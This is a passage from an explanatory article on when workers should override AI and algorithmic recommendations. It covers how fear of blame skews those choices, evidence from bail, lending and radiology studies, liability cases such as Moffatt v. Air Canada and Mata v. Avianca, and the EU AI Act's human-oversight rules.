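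Good overrides elsewhere also drew on information that the tool lacked or had misread. The buyers who kept new car parts had heard from suppliers about demand that had not yet reached the sales data, and the hotline staff could check the records that the tool had misread. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the score was based on past child-welfare records that the teams could also see, so they could more easily tell what a new phone call added. The gains came mostly from the more complicated reports, including those where the teams expressed doubt.

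Workers who override badly may still be right occasionally, and those who override well are often no more confident, so confidence seems to be no guide. The parts buyers rejected most of the tool's suggestions, though they had better information about only a few of the products. Good overriders are selective and act on a specific reason, such as a manufacturer having just doubled its orders for a certain pump, rather than a general one like "I know this market," which would apply to every suggestion.

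Closer scrutiny alone does not produce this selectiveness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient bail decisions in borderline cases rose by 30 to 40 per cent where a tool recommended leniency, which is consistent with the recommendation making such a decision less risky for the judge. In both studies, something other than the evidence about the defendant changed how often judges followed the tool.

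### The outcome nobody sees

Any employer who wants to know whether its own staff override well will face what statisticians call a selection problem, as these researchers did, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. In the bail study, the court records alone put the share of judges who do worse than the tool anywhere from none to 98 per cent, depending on whether one assumes that every detained defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have offended. Only a comparison between judges with similar defendants narrowed the estimate to about 90 per cent.

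| Decision | What the records leave out | How researchers dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | How detained defendants would have behaved | Compared judges to whom the roster had sent similar defendants |
| Hiring | How rejected applicants would have worked out | Followed applicants whom managers passed over and hired later |
| Stocking car parts | Profit if the shop had followed the tool | Ignored the buyers' overrides in randomly chosen shops |
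| Child protection | What happened to children in families nobody visited | Used hospital records that cover every child |
| Anaemia treatment | Haemoglobin at the dose the doctor did not give | Left it open and studied only acceptance |

Each solution has a drawback. The retailer had to ignore its buyers in some shops for a year, which is acceptable for brake parts but hard to imagine for bail. Hospital records include injuries serious enough for an admission but miss neglect that never leads to one. Applicants who were still available a month later may differ from those who had found another job, although Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that delay was related to quality. In the anaemia case, every patient's monthly blood test shows the effect of the dose they received, but not what the other dose would have done.

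Even a company that knows its records lack some outcomes can draw the wrong lesson from them, because one kind of mistake is missing more often than the other. If a judge releases someone against advice and that person commits a crime, the crime can be recorded, but no record can show that someone detained against advice would have stayed out of trouble and returned for trial. Going by the rates in the bail study, slightly more than half of the judges' overrides were detentions against advice.

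A simple comparison from the same court shows how such a record can mislead. Defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than low-risk defendants whom the tool had also wanted to release. This gap doesn't show that the lenient overrides were mistakes, because the tool had scored the first group as more dangerous to begin with, and they would have done worse even if the judges had picked the safest among them. Judging the overrides requires comparing the people released with those the judges kept in jail, whom the figure doesn't cover.

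The same gap distorts an ordinary performance review. Suppose two loan officers each override the bank's software 50 times in a year. One approves applicants the software recommended refusing, and ten of them default. The other refuses applicants the software recommended approving, 40 of whom would have repaid in full. The bank's files list ten bad loans for the first officer and none for the second.

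## How fear of blame changes the choice

The first loan officer has a good reason to stop approving applicants against the software's advice, even if he still thinks that most of them would repay. If he had followed the advice, his record would be better, but the forty people who repaid would have got no loan.

### The worker's own threshold

The basic override threshold depends only on the harm A from a wrong acceptance and the harm B from a wrong override. But the choice also has consequences for the worker herself. Let x be the blame she expects for a wrong acceptance and y the blame she expects for a wrong override, in the same units as the harm. Let d be the burden on her of any override, right or wrong, such as filling in a form or missing a target.

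- Following the AI costs her p × (A + x).
- Overriding it costs her (1 − p) × (B + y) + d.

She will override when the first amount is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

p > (B + y + d) ÷ (A + x + B + y)

Suppose that a wrong acceptance does twice as much harm as a wrong override, so A is 2, B is 1 and the basic threshold is 0.33. Nobody will blame her for a wrong acceptance, but a wrong override brings blame of 2, and each override, right or wrong, adds a burden of 0.5. Her own threshold rises to 3.5 ÷ 5, or 0.70.

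In the example of 1,000 cases, the worker's p was 0.40 when she felt doubt, which was high enough to justify an override. With these personal losses she will follow the AI instead, because she loses 0.8 on average by following it and 2.3 by overriding it. The average harm to everyone else is 0.8 if she follows the AI and 0.6 if she overrides it, so following it in all 150 of her doubtful cases does 30 units of extra harm.

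The formula counts the harm to other people in full and adds the blame to it, so this worker isn't selfish. If she gave their harm half as much weight as her own costs, her threshold would be 0.86.

The table shows how different personal consequences change her choice. If she considers only the harm, she should override the AI when p is 0.40 and follow it when p is 0.25.

| Blame for a wrong acceptance (x) | Blame for a wrong override (y) | Cost of every override (d) | Her threshold | p = 0.40 | p = 0.25 |
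|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | Overrides | Follows |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Follows | Follows |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | Follows | Follows |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | Follows | Follows |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | Overrides | Follows |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.43 | Follows | Follows |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Overrides | Overrides |

Blame in proportion to the harm does not distort her choice, as in the row with blame of 2 and 1. An employer can therefore hold staff strictly to account without making them timid or reckless. Equal blame for both mistakes distorts the choice when one is more harmful than the other.

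The cost d, which comes with every override, affects the choice differently from blame. A worker who is nearly certain that the AI is wrong has little to fear from y, because she will probably turn out to be right, but she still bears d. If d is larger than A and x together, she will follow the advice even though she is nearly certain it is wrong. A target like naviHealth's can have this effect, because an extra day counts against the case manager's average whether or not the patient needs it.

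Some of d may also be a loss to the employer. If the half unit in the example is working time, the employer's threshold for an override rises to 0.50, and a doubt of 0.40 no longer justifies one for either the employer or the worker. A missed target hurts only the worker, so it pushes her away from the choice that is best overall.

In the last row, the blame is reversed. Managers are angry with anyone who accepts a bad recommendation, perhaps because newspapers have just exposed the company for following its software blindly. The worker's threshold falls to 0.20, so she overrides on weak doubts. When tiredness doubled her false doubts, she felt doubt in 240 cases and was right in 60 of them. Overriding in all 240 would prevent 120 units of harm and cause 180, though her managers might still praise her independence.

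Blame also depends on whether anyone finds out about the mistake. *Who decides?*, an article by McKay (2025) for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, notes that in lending and bail this happens only after a lenient decision. A loan officer who approves a loan against the software's advice risks a visible default, so he has reason to follow a recommendation to refuse. If the software recommends approval, he risks little by refusing, because no one will find out that the refusal was needless. Fear of blame can therefore make the same person too ready to follow recommendations to refuse and too ready to override recommendations to approve.

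### How people judge doctors who disagree with AI

Experiments can test whether x or y is larger in practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) did so with American adults in March 2020, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system that the hospital routinely used. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or chose the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every version.

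Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so lower scores mean more blame. The researchers analysed responses from 1,356 of the 2,060 people who finished, excluding the rest mainly for failing comprehension questions. Jurors might want doctors to follow the AI, to follow standard care or to do both, or they might leave the choice to the doctor.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany. German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, so the team tested 248 physicians from four academic hospitals as well as members of the public. The table sorts the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

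| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, jurors rated doctors about 1.2 points higher when the doctor and the AI agreed, whichever dose the patient received, and about 0.7 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. They seemed to want doctors to agree with the AI and to give the standard dose, and they cared more about agreement with the AI than with the medical profession.

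In the 2023 American sample, the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.4 points, and the standard dose 0.3. The pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the effect of the AI had shrunk to about a third of its earlier size. The public may have become less impressed by AI. The researchers also worded the question slightly differently and excluded almost half of the American participants, so the two samples may not be fully comparable.

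The German physicians judged most leniently. They thought that accepting an unusual dose from the AI was as reasonable as accepting a standard one, and they were hardest on the doctor who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice. If court experts think alike, German doctors also have a reason to follow the AI's advice.

A doctor who rejects the AI's advice faces the most blame when that advice is also the standard treatment. Rejecting it then lowered the doctor's score by 1.9 points in 2020 and 0.7 in 2023. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the scores for accepting and rejecting it were within about half a point of each other in every group. A doctor may know something that makes a patient an exception to a rule that both the profession and the software would apply. Speaking up can do the most good in that case, but the doctor also expects the most blame for being wrong.

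Most of these ratings are above 4, the middle of the scale. On average, people accepted that a reasonable doctor could have made nearly all of these decisions, including some that went against the AI.

### The bleed that the AI found

Radiologists face a sharper version of the problem, because the AI's finding stays on record. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented 1,300 or so American adults with two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain case:

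| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it misses bleeds | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist wrongly accepted the AI's advice when it also missed the bleed, and wrongly overrode it when it found the bleed. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions. The AI's disagreement hurt the radiologist a good deal, clearly more than its agreement protected him. The agreement hardly protected him at all, since the drop from 56 to 50 per cent could be chance if the five groups in the experiment were about equal in size.

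Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as "magic" that gets everything right. Hindsight probably contributes as well, because an AI alert can point out an abnormality that a radiologist missed. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, wrote decades ago that lay jurors find it hard to excuse a trained person for missing an abnormality once somebody has pointed it out and they can see it themselves.

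Jurors may also have a fair point, since someone who wrongly dismisses a warning has usually been more careless than someone who had none. But a lawsuit shows them only the alert that was right, not the false alarms the same radiologist correctly dismissed. Telling jurors how often the software makes mistakes gives them some of that history, which may be why it made them more lenient.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that the same group published in March 2026. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. He looked at the scan once in the first version, after the alert, while in the second he looked at it without the AI and then again after the alert. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that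 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient in the first version and 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) in the second.

The second share is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so a second look may remove most of the extra blame. The design cannot show whether jurors gave credit for looking twice or for forming an opinion before seeing the alert. That matters to hospitals because looking twice takes more of the radiologist's time than looking once before the alert.

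Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, described radiologists' incentive to Penn State: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird expects this to lead to extra scans, tests and anxiety for patients. Suppose, as an invented example, that a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a needless follow-up scan, and that 93 of every 100 alerts of a certain kind are false. Following up all 100 does 93 units of harm and dismissing them all does 70, so the radiologist should dismiss them. If blame makes each miss twice as bad for him, he will count the harm of dismissing them as 140, and all 100 patients will get the scan.

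Fear of missing something also affects how radiologists treat scans that the AI clears. A radiologist who wrongly overrides an all-clear orders a needless scan, for which patients rarely sue. Berlin found that most malpractice suits against radiologists in Cook County, Illinois, were about missed diagnoses. The safest habit for avoiding lawsuits is therefore to accept nearly every alert and override all-clears on slight doubts.

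### A standard nobody can meet

Shefali Patil of the University of Texas at Austin and Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers of Johns Hopkins wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce mistakes, but leave them to decide when to rely on it and to answer for the result. They called this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians", as quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Doctors must avoid relying on the AI when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right, often without being able to see how it reached its answer.

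In an interview in Texas McCombs' *Doctors Need Better Guidance on AI*, Patil discusses "superhumanization", a term from psychology for the tendency to credit doctors with extraordinary mental, physical and moral capacities and to hold them to unrealistic standards. A patient who thinks this way may assume that a good doctor would always know whether to trust the AI.

No doctor could avoid every mistake. Even the perceptive worker in the example of 1,000 cases would make many, whether she acted on her doubts about the AI's advice or ignored them. If her employer blames her for each one, her choice only affects whether she is blamed for wrongly overriding the AI or for wrongly following it.

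Blaming workers equally for every mistake makes them treat serious and trivial mistakes as more alike than they are, though it may seem the fairest way to apply such a standard. The nurse who considered a missed heart attack 20 times as bad as an unnecessary examination would keep a patient whose chance of a heart attack was above about 5 per cent. If she also expects either mistake to bring blame as bad as 20 unnecessary examinations, that threshold rises to 34 per cent, and she would send home a patient with a one in four chance of a heart attack.

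Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers offer an argument without new data, and experiments support only part of it. They cite research in which people consistently hold physicians more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. But mock jurors did not demand perfection in Bernstein's brain case. About half cleared a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed, though they were much harder on a radiologist who missed it after disagreeing with the AI. Doctors seem to face uneven blame more than an impossible standard, and uneven blame is easier for a hospital to correct.

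Psychiatrists and other physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected blame whether they disagreed with the AI or trusted it. They worried about the legal risk when their own assessment did not match the AI's. One said that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would be "still the psychiatrist's fault".

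### Advice as a shield

An AI recommendation can change a worker's decision by telling her something new about the case or by changing how much she would lose from a mistake. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) separates these effects in a mathematical model. A decision-maker chooses between a safe option and a risky one, as when a judge jails or releases a defendant. She and the algorithm advising her each have private information. If she departs from its recommendation and is wrong, she suffers an extra loss. This is the case above with y but without x or d, so her threshold becomes (B + y) ÷ (A + B + y).

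The extra loss may come from audits or public criticism, but McLaughlin and Spiess point out that it may also come from the worker's own mind. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they measure both from a reference point. If the recommendation becomes that point, a mistake made by going against it will hurt more, even if no manager finds out.

In their simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each hold a number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Each therefore knows half of what matters. The algorithm recommends release if its own number is one half or less. Suppose that a wrong release does 2 units of harm and a wrong detention does 1. The average harm per 100 defendants then works out as follows:

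- 33 units if the judge decides without the algorithm.
- 17 units if the judge takes the recommendation into account and has no fear of departing from it.
- 21 units if the judge never dares to release anyone against the recommendation.
- 38 units if the judge never dares to depart from it in either direction.

The last judge does worse than one with no algorithm, because her half of the knowledge no longer affects any decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that advice can do harm this way. A judge who is certain has no reason to fear blame, so the effect is greatest in the difficult cases where her information is most needed. An algorithm should therefore sometimes give advice that differs from the decision it would make on its own, or give none when its prediction is uncertain.

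In the model, this fear is assumed rather than measured. The best field evidence comes from Kentucky, where Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. A court officer described each case to a judge by phone and could include the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high). That level came from a 12-question checklist on matters such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, a far simpler tool than a modern AI system.

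In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release people at low or moderate risk without asking for money. Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50 per cent, even though the checklist stayed the same and judges who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about the defendant. Some judges had not used the risk levels before the law made them part of every call. After allowing for that, Albright attributes a rise of 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

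Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason of a few words, such as "flight risk", so d was close to zero and paperwork cannot explain much of the change. Albright's explanation is that judges are blamed less for a mistake if it agrees with the recommendation. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Albright cites judges in New York who routinely said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to.

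This explanation is plausible, but court records don't measure blame, so it remains unproven. Judges may have complied because they respected the legislature or because they took the law as a sign of how lenient the public wanted them to be. Kentucky judges' protection from blame also came from a state law. A bank employee who says "the software recommended it" may get less protection.

A worker can also be blamed for departing from a recommendation. Albright describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Fear of such criticism may be why, just before contested elections, the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied more often followed advice to detain.

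Protection from blame can sometimes improve a decision. Before Kentucky's law took effect, judges there gave lenient bail in only 32 per cent of cases, although the checklist rated 90 per cent of defendants as low or moderate risk. Suppose a wrong release causes 2 units of harm and 3 units of blame for the judge, while a wrong detention causes 1 unit of harm and no blame. The judge will detain anyone with more than a 17 per cent chance of offending, although the right threshold, based on harm alone, is 33 per cent. A recommendation to release that removes the blame moves her threshold back to 33 per cent. If she was already deciding well, the same protection would make her too lenient.

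Evidence from other occupations suggests that following advice shifts only some of the blame to the adviser. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equal shares. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the adviser's average score was about 38 if the adviser was human and 36 if it was an AI. People did not punish the decision-maker any differently in the two cases. An AI adviser therefore protected the decision-maker from blame almost as much as a human one did, but the decision-maker still bore most of the responsibility.

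Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested the concern that officials would rely too much on an algorithm for fear of being punished for departing from it. They ran two survey experiments about judges with three representative American samples and found no support for their hypothesised pattern. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albright, who observed judges rather than the public. A judge may fear criticism that the public would not make, and her threshold depends on the blame she expects.

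Expected blame may also depend on whether people feel they had a choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions a support system left open to its overseers affected how responsible they felt. But having two, four or six options made no significant difference, so the effect apparently came from having any choice at all.

### From mock jurors to real verdicts

Nobody knows yet how well the mock verdicts predict real ones. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and those that go to trial can take years. Lawsuits seem to follow new technology more and more quickly. By Berlin's figures, the first lawsuit came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. But in 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still found too few negligence cases involving AI to study.

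Participants in these experiments read a short description and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, see the scan, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. An expert for the defence might explain how many false alarms the software produces, which would lower the blame, and an expert for the patient might show the bleed on a large screen with the AI's mark around it. These effects could cancel out or favour one side.

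The experiments mostly found that people blame a wrong override more than a wrong acceptance, across German and American samples, cancer and stroke cases, and ratings and yes-or-no questions. The size of the difference is unstable, as the fall from 1.2 points to 0.4 shows. The 75 per cent figure is not a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit.

A difference in how individual jurors judge a case could become larger when they decide as a jury. If 12 jurors voted once, independently of each other, and a simple majority decided, a 75 per cent chance of each juror siding with the patient would give the patient a majority about 95 per cent of the time. A 53 per cent chance would give the patient a majority about 47 per cent of the time. Real juries do not decide like this, and discussion may pull them either way, but a moderate shift in opinion can matter a lot in a close case.

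The experiments also begin after the patient has been harmed, but as Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk depends partly on how likely harm is. Suppose that, when a patient is harmed, the doctor is found liable in 50 per cent of cases if she followed bad advice and 75 per cent if she overrode it. If she is sure enough of her private information that overriding halves the chance of harm, overriding lowers her overall risk. For every 100 patients who would be harmed if she followed the advice, she would be found liable in 37.5 cases if she overrode it, compared with 50 if she followed it. Fear of blame should therefore stop her from overriding mainly when her doubt about the advice is moderate.

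Lawyers negotiate settlements with a likely verdict in mind, so even a rough guess about how juries will decide affects what hospitals and insurers pay. Hospitals and insurers may then write that guess into their policies. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors calculate their liability patient by patient, and expect legal norms to reach them through hospital rules and insurers' advice. If a hospital tells its doctors to document every disagreement with the AI because its lawyers have read about the 75 per cent, d rises for all of them.

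Mock trials are a poor guide to how a manager will judge a worker who uses AI. Most of these workers will never face a jury. A loan officer, for example, answers to a manager who has a list of bad loans, hears no expert witnesses and has probably never seen the software's error rate.

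## Who is responsible in law

A loan officer whose overrides go badly may lose a bonus or his job, but a court will seldom make him repay the loans. Under a rule called vicarious liability, employers in most legal systems have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause while doing their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rationale is that the employer chose the work, profits from it, and can insure against mistakes that would financially ruin an employee.

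An employer is liable when its employee carelessly harms someone at work, and AI advice doesn't change this rule. A hospital owes compensation if its nurse carelessly accepts a wrong dose from the software, and also if she carelessly overrides a right one. But suppose the hospital had approved the software, the dose looked normal and any sensible nurse would have given it. The nurse wasn't careless, so the patient has to prove that someone else was at fault, such as a manager who bought the tool without testing it, or the vendor that sold it. If nobody can show why the software went wrong, the patient may get nothing.

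Employees can be liable too. In common-law countries a patient may sue a careless nurse as well as the hospital, though few people sue someone who cannot pay. In *Lister v Romford Ice*, an English case of 1957, a lorry driver had injured a fellow worker, and the House of Lords let the employer recover the compensation from the driver. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims in ordinary cases. California requires employers to cover losses that staff incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. German courts limit what an employer can recover according to how careless the employee was.

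These rules usually make the company pay for a mistake, but the worker who made it is still accountable to the employer, and the rules do not prevent dismissal.

### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known case about a company's liability for its AI involved a customer and a chatbot, but no employee. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied within the week and got no refund.

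In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated wrong information from an airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. That claim succeeds if a business owes the customer a duty of care, carelessly says something untrue, and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

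Air Canada's argument would also have excused it for wrong advice from its human staff, although vicarious liability generally makes employers answer for what their staff do at work. The airline also argued that the right answer was one click away. Rivers replied that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded Moffatt about 651 dollars in damages, or 812 with interest and fees.

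The ruling has little authority as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The airline, represented by an employee, relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a more thorough defence might have done better on that point. But the main holding is hard to fault. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regarded it as an incremental step from older cases about the liability of people who use pre-programmed automated tools.

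If an Air Canada agent had read Moffatt the chatbot's answer over the phone, the airline would have owed the same money, but it could also have disciplined the agent. Since the customer does not have to check the answer, the airline may decide that the agent should have. The law that protects the customer does not settle whether staff are responsible to the airline for checking.

### The lawyer who signs

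Licensed professionals have their own duty, which an employer cannot take over. A hospital may pay the damages for a doctor's mistake, but the medical regulator can still suspend the doctor. The clearest recent examples come from law, because lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases an AI system made up.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited, some of which ChatGPT had invented. Judge Kevin Castel fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. A major reason for the penalty was that the two lawyers and their firm stood by the invented cases after the other side and the court questioned them.

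Later courts have been harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Only one had used ChatGPT, but the other two had put their names to the filings without checking what he added. A month earlier, the High Court in England referred a solicitor to his regulator for relying on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who mislead a court in this way risk contempt proceedings.

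Holding lawyers responsible for false citations in AI output is a strict form of the last-person rule, and it is mostly fair. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out for certain within minutes whether a case exists, and the lawyer has full authority to delete the citation. A radiologist cannot look up whether the AI is right about a faint shadow, so courts would be wrong to apply the lawyers' standard to every professional who signs off AI output. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance makes a similar allowance for lawyers, because the amount of checking it expects depends on the tool and the task.

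Courts differ on what the lawyer's firm should answer for. The Alabama judge did not punish the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and reacted quickly when the problem came out. The written policy protected the employer, while the individual lawyers faced the consequences. The English judges put more weight on management. They said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures, and that in future cases the court would ask whether they had. The English approach seems better, because a firm can publish a sensible policy and still give a junior lawyer two hours for a job that takes six.

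### What the vendor agreed to

Software vendors' standard contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and make the customer responsible for checking outputs. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for dosing software under such a contract, and a fault in the software harms patients to whom the hospital then owes $2 million. The hospital can recover $100,000 from the vendor and must pay the other $1.9 million itself. It has also promised to have each dose checked, and the nurse who does the checking has never seen the contract.

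The patients did not sign the contract either, so they can sue the vendor directly. They have to show that the software was defective or that the vendor was careless, and the vendor will reply that it supplied only advice. American courts have long accepted a related argument from drug companies, which can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. The vendor might also argue that the nurse's failure to reject the dose was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between the original fault and the harm, so that whoever was at fault first owes nothing.

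The EU's new directive on defective products counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, and that liability is not reduced if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. A patient could therefore claim full compensation from the maker of defective dosing software even if a nurse should have noticed the error. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software.

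### Europe's rules on human oversight

Liability rules apply after harm occurs, while other laws try to prevent it by requiring a person to take part in the decision. These laws vary a good deal in how much power they give that person.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those for hiring, managing workers, assessing credit and diagnosing patients, and it distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it in their work. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* (2026), providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its output, stop it and "disregard, override or reverse the output" (as quoted by activeMind.legal). Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and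 authority, and to give them the support they need.

Together the two articles come close to what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. An override button that does nothing would breach Article 14. A manager who reverses every override without reading it would deny the overseer the authority that Article 26 requires. On paper, the Act gives the overseer real power and not just a duty to sign. It also puts the legal duties on companies. A deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act sets no fine for the employee who oversaw the system.

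But the power need not go to the worker who meets the customer. The German bank could comply by giving it to a risk analyst at head office, and its loan consultants would still have to explain refusals they did not make. It would help them to be able to pass a case to the analyst, as staff can at the lenders whose software marks unclear cases yellow, but Article 26 does not clearly require the bank to let them.

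The Act also contains little about how much time overseers need. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they set up oversight. An overseer with 200 files a day may have competence, training and formal authority but too little time to use them. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time, and a regulator may eventually take that view.

Article 14 does mention automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. The criticism is convincing, because a provider can print a warning on the screen but does not decide how many files the overseer gets or what happens to her if she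 disagrees with the system. The employer decides both, and also controls the conditions in which Le and Kunz found that accountability mattered most, which were a complicated procedure and a backlog of urgent tasks.

The Act also does not expressly forbid employers to punish workers for overriding an AI system. It extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. This would help an employee who reports that her override button does not work, but would not obviously help one given a poor appraisal for using the button too often.

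### Later start dates, and exceptions for old systems

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July, a few days before that date. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone and postponed them:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to National Law Review (2026) include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.
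- 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product already subject to EU safety law, such as a medical device.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The German bank has used its lending tool since 2017, so it may never have to comply if it keeps the tool roughly as it is. The exemption gives banks a reason to keep ageing systems, even though new ones would have to come with a way to override them. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

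The amendments also allow the European Commission to limit some requirements, including Article 14, for AI in regulated products where the product's own safety rules give equal or better protection. The Commission must settle the details by 2 August 2027. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would still have to choose overseers with competence and authority.

A weaker duty already applies to every kind of AI. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July they have had to "take measures to support" that knowledge, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. This is more realistic, since no employer can guarantee what a worker has learned. It also makes it harder for a worker to blame a mistake on poor training, because almost any course will count as a measure.

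### When a score is already the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and national law. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

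The word "solely" could let a lender avoid the rule by having an employee click a button and then claiming that a human decided. To prevent this, guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. By that test, clicking the "make a decision" button at the German bank does not count as human involvement.

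In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and when she asked the agency how it had worked out the score, it disclosed only the general method. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is low. Without this ruling, the woman would have had no remedy, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency claimed not to have decided anything.

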